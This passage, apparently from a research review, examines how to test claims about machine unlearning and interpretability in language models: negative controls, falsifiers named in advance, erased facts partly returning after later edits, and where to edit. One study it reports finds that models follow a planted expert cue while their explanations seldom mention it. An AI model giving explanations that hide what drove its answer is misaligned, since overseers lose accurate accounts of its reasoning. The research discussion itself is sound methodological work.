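The number researchers most often fail to measure is how frequently the favourable result appears when the claim is false. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) recommends measuring this rate and adding negative controls instead of more positive examples. In the worked example, the random layers provide an estimate. If 14 of 20 random sets of three layers also reach chance with as little damage, the report's result appears about 70% of the time even when the layers have no special role. The result can then multiply the odds that layers 12 to 14 held the knowledge by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4. A reader who initially gave the claim a one-third probability should raise it to about 42% at most.

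A comparison with a random control still overstates the evidence if the researchers tried many layers and reported only the best. RMU's usual layer comes from such a search, as Kim and colleagues point out. If each layer had a 20% chance of success without holding the knowledge, and the results were independent, trying ten layers would produce at least one success 89% of the time ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). Researchers therefore need to search just as much when choosing the random control.

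### Naming the falsifier in advance

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have exposed a flaw. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies this idea to prediction software, and *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a version for mechanistic claims. In this version, researchers pair each favourable result with a nuisance explanation, a way to get the same number even if the claim is false. They name the control result that would falsify the inference and check that the test could have detected the effect.

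Eftekharizadeh tested whether a model's explanation of its own answer draws on whatever caused the answer. The planted cause was a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This sentence made the three main models give that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations seldom mentioned the expert.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the option the expert had named was easy to recover from the hidden states ($R^2 = 0.95$). Erasing the direction that encoded it shifted the start of the explanation by only 0.28% as much as changing the expert's choice did. Random directions with similar geometry had a smaller effect, which would usually count as a successful control. But directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, while the criterion fixed in advance required clearly less than half.

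Eftekharizadeh also tested whether a few components carried the effect, but two measures of the test's sensitivity were 0.57 and 1.85, below the required 2.0. A negative result could therefore have meant either that the effect was spread across many components or that the test was too weak. One additional model passed the main criterion on one measure, but in that model the real direction changed the hidden states about three times as much as the scrambled directions did, so the size of the edit could explain the pass.

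Most of this carries over to unlearning. For the worked example, it might look like this:

| Claim | Nuisance explanation | Result that would count against the claim | Check that the test could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights kept the knowledge | Retraining taught the answers or tricks for guessing them | A retain-only model recovers as much | The original model scores well after the same retraining |
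| The weights lost the knowledge | The block resists this kind of retraining | Rounding the weights, or retraining on other facts, brings answers back | The test recovers facts that researchers have deliberately hidden in a similar model |
| The three layers held the knowledge | They only pass it on | A retain-only model gains nothing from the transplanted layers | The same transplant works for facts planted in those layers |

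Unlearning experiments can use a control similar to scrambled labels. Researchers can run the same update on the same layers with a forget set about another subject, such as astronomy, and stop when the weights have changed by the same amount. If biology accuracy falls just as far, the drop in the original experiment had little to do with the forget set being about biology.

Researchers also need to choose the measure in advance. Wang and Veitch found that attention heads selected by probes did slightly better than random heads on multiple-choice scores but no better on written answers. A location might therefore seem to matter more than a random one on WMDP's multiple-choice questions but not in conversation.

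Unlearning experiments differ from Eftekharizadeh's study in two ways. First, the cause in that study was known because it had been planted, which is not true of a model's knowledge of biology. Second, a failed test in that study means only that the claim is not established, so a weak test cannot help the claim. A claim of removal is a claim that knowledge is absent, which a weak test makes easier to defend, so it depends much more on the check in the last column.

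Tests can also miss removal that did happen. Luo and colleagues trained 502 models to see whether a standard test could detect that a model had never seen a particular training example. The test did better than chance on average but missed many of these exact deletions.

Lin and Liu (2026) make a related proposal in the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They want authors to list the assumptions behind a causal claim, stress-test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if it failed. Their audit of 30 papers found no dedicated section on such assumptions, but the coders worked from titles and abstracts, where no such section could appear. A smaller audit of ten papers, by one coder who also searched the main text, found none either.

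### Facts that return after later edits

Even a well-designed test describes a model only at the time of testing. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) erased facts one after another from three small language models, using a published method that calculates each edit directly instead of training the model. The first edit targeted the Eiffel Tower's location, the next targeted the Colosseum, and the last targeted insulin. After each edit, Schessl measured the average loss on the words of the Eiffel Tower answer.

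In Qwen2-0.5B, this loss was 0.05 before editing and 8.91 after the first edit. It then fell to 5.21 after the second fact was removed and to 4.85 after the third. In Qwen3-0.6B, it was 9.88 after the insulin edit, down from 13.20. TinyLlama showed little change, but it had barely learned the fact before editing.

The return was partial. A loss of 4.85 corresponds to a probability of about 0.8% per token, up from 0.01% after the first edit but far below the original 95%, so the model would still rarely give the answer. Some of the increase may also come from general damage that spreads probability more evenly over all tokens. Qwen has a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, so picking one at random gives a loss of 11.9. At 13.20, the right answer was less likely than a random token, so damage alone could have raised its probability. Applying the same later edits to a retain-only model would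 help separate returning knowledge from this effect.

The order of edits also mattered. Erasing the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre from Qwen3-0.6B left the loss on the Colosseum, which neither edit targeted, at 0.85 in one order and 6.50 in the other. Schessl used six concepts, one edit strength and no repeated runs, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

Other work has found similar reversals when a model unlearns whole classes in sequence. In *CATA* (2026), accuracy on classes unlearned earlier partly recovered after later unlearning requests. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026) suggests that later updates move the boundaries between classes, so that forgotten examples end up back in recognisable regions. A developer who relies on the 25% in the worked example would therefore have to repeat the tests after every later edit, including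 edits on unrelated subjects.

### Knowing where a fact is and choosing where to edit

*Storage Is Not Strategy* argues that where a model stores a fact and which weights unlearning should update are separate questions. Even if the report were right about the three layers, it would not follow that unlearning should target them. The researchers trained synthetic facts into Qwen2.5-7B through one of two known sets of weights, either the model's own or a small add-on called LoRA. A localisation score identified the right set almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.981. They then unlearned 36 facts with NPO through each set. Updating LoRA gave the better result for 35 of them, and the better set to update was the one that stored the fact for only 17.

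The figure of 17 resembles chance because one method wins almost everywhere. If half of the facts were in each set, as the paper's use of matched pairs suggests, that method would match the storage location about half the time. The experiment shows that one option can be better regardless of where the facts are stored. Location could still help in choosing between two places that are otherwise equally easy to edit, and the paper says that localisation is not uninformative.

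The best place to update may also depend on the unlearning loss. The team ranked groups of weights by the predicted effect of an update, and the selections for NPO and SimNPO had a Jaccard overlap of 0.143. For sets of equal size, this means that they shared only a quarter of their groups. A fact's location in the original model cannot depend on the loss used later. However, the rankings used predicted effects, so the low overlap does not prove that the best choices differ that much.

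Evidence about the layer at which a model's answer becomes stable may be more useful. For each token, Kim and colleagues' method, TULIP, uses the logit lens to find the layer from which the correct token remains the top prediction, and applies unlearning there. On Llama-3.1-8B, with ten TOFU authors to forget, TULIP reached a forget quality of 0.89, compared with 0.14 for RMU at one fixed layer, and left the model equally useful. The two methods also use different losses, but choosing layers this way improved existing methods too.

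### What can be claimed without a retain-only model

No retain-only model exists for most pretrained knowledge, which rules out several tests in the table. The position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) would reserve the word "unlearning" for results that researchers judge against retraining, and it classes WMDP as a measure of capability suppression. On that view, the invented report could still include the claim that its update suppressed correct answers to these questions, with a stated loss of other abilities.

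Without a retain-only model, researchers could still use relearning on independent facts to show that knowledge remained, since that test needs only an upper limit on how many answers the model could have guessed. They could also compare methods. Lee, Kim and Jo recalculated their patching score for 150 unlearned models without using the retain-only model, and the ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.994). Such a ranking can show that one update erased more than another, but not that either erased everything. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) tests for statistical dependence in a model's outputs on the forgotten data, which requires no second model. Passing this test would support a claim only about the outputs.

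A retain-only model does not remove all doubt either. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that the retained data may contain related information, and that a single reference model reflects one way of training. Training several retain-only models with different random seeds would give a range for comparison.

### Claims about the form of knowledge

None of the seven tests can support some claims, such as claims about how a model stores knowledge. Removing one direction from an RMU model's hidden states brings back many answers, which is good evidence that the block had the form of a direction, but the knowledge behind it could have any form. A model might keep a separate entry for each author's birthplace, or use one shared direction for birthplaces with a different value for each author, and unlearning could produce the same wrong answers in both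 cases.

The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes such cases as hypotheses that the available interactions cannot separate. It compares them to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same and cannot be told apart without a magnet. Sparse autoencoders do not solve the problem on their own. They find features that reconstruct the hidden states well, but other sets of features might do so too. Lin and Liu cite work by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features from a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

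A better test of the shared direction would be to copy its value from the model's hidden state for one author into its hidden state for another. The second author's stated birthplace should change to the first author's, while everything else about the second author stays the same. This should also work for authors not used to find the direction. Directions fitted to scrambled birthplaces would serve as the control.

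The choice of authors matters too. If everyone born in Seoul in the data also writes in Korean, the direction might encode language or nationality instead of birthplace, and swaps between such authors could not distinguish these possibilities. The test needs some authors who were born in one country and write in the language of another.
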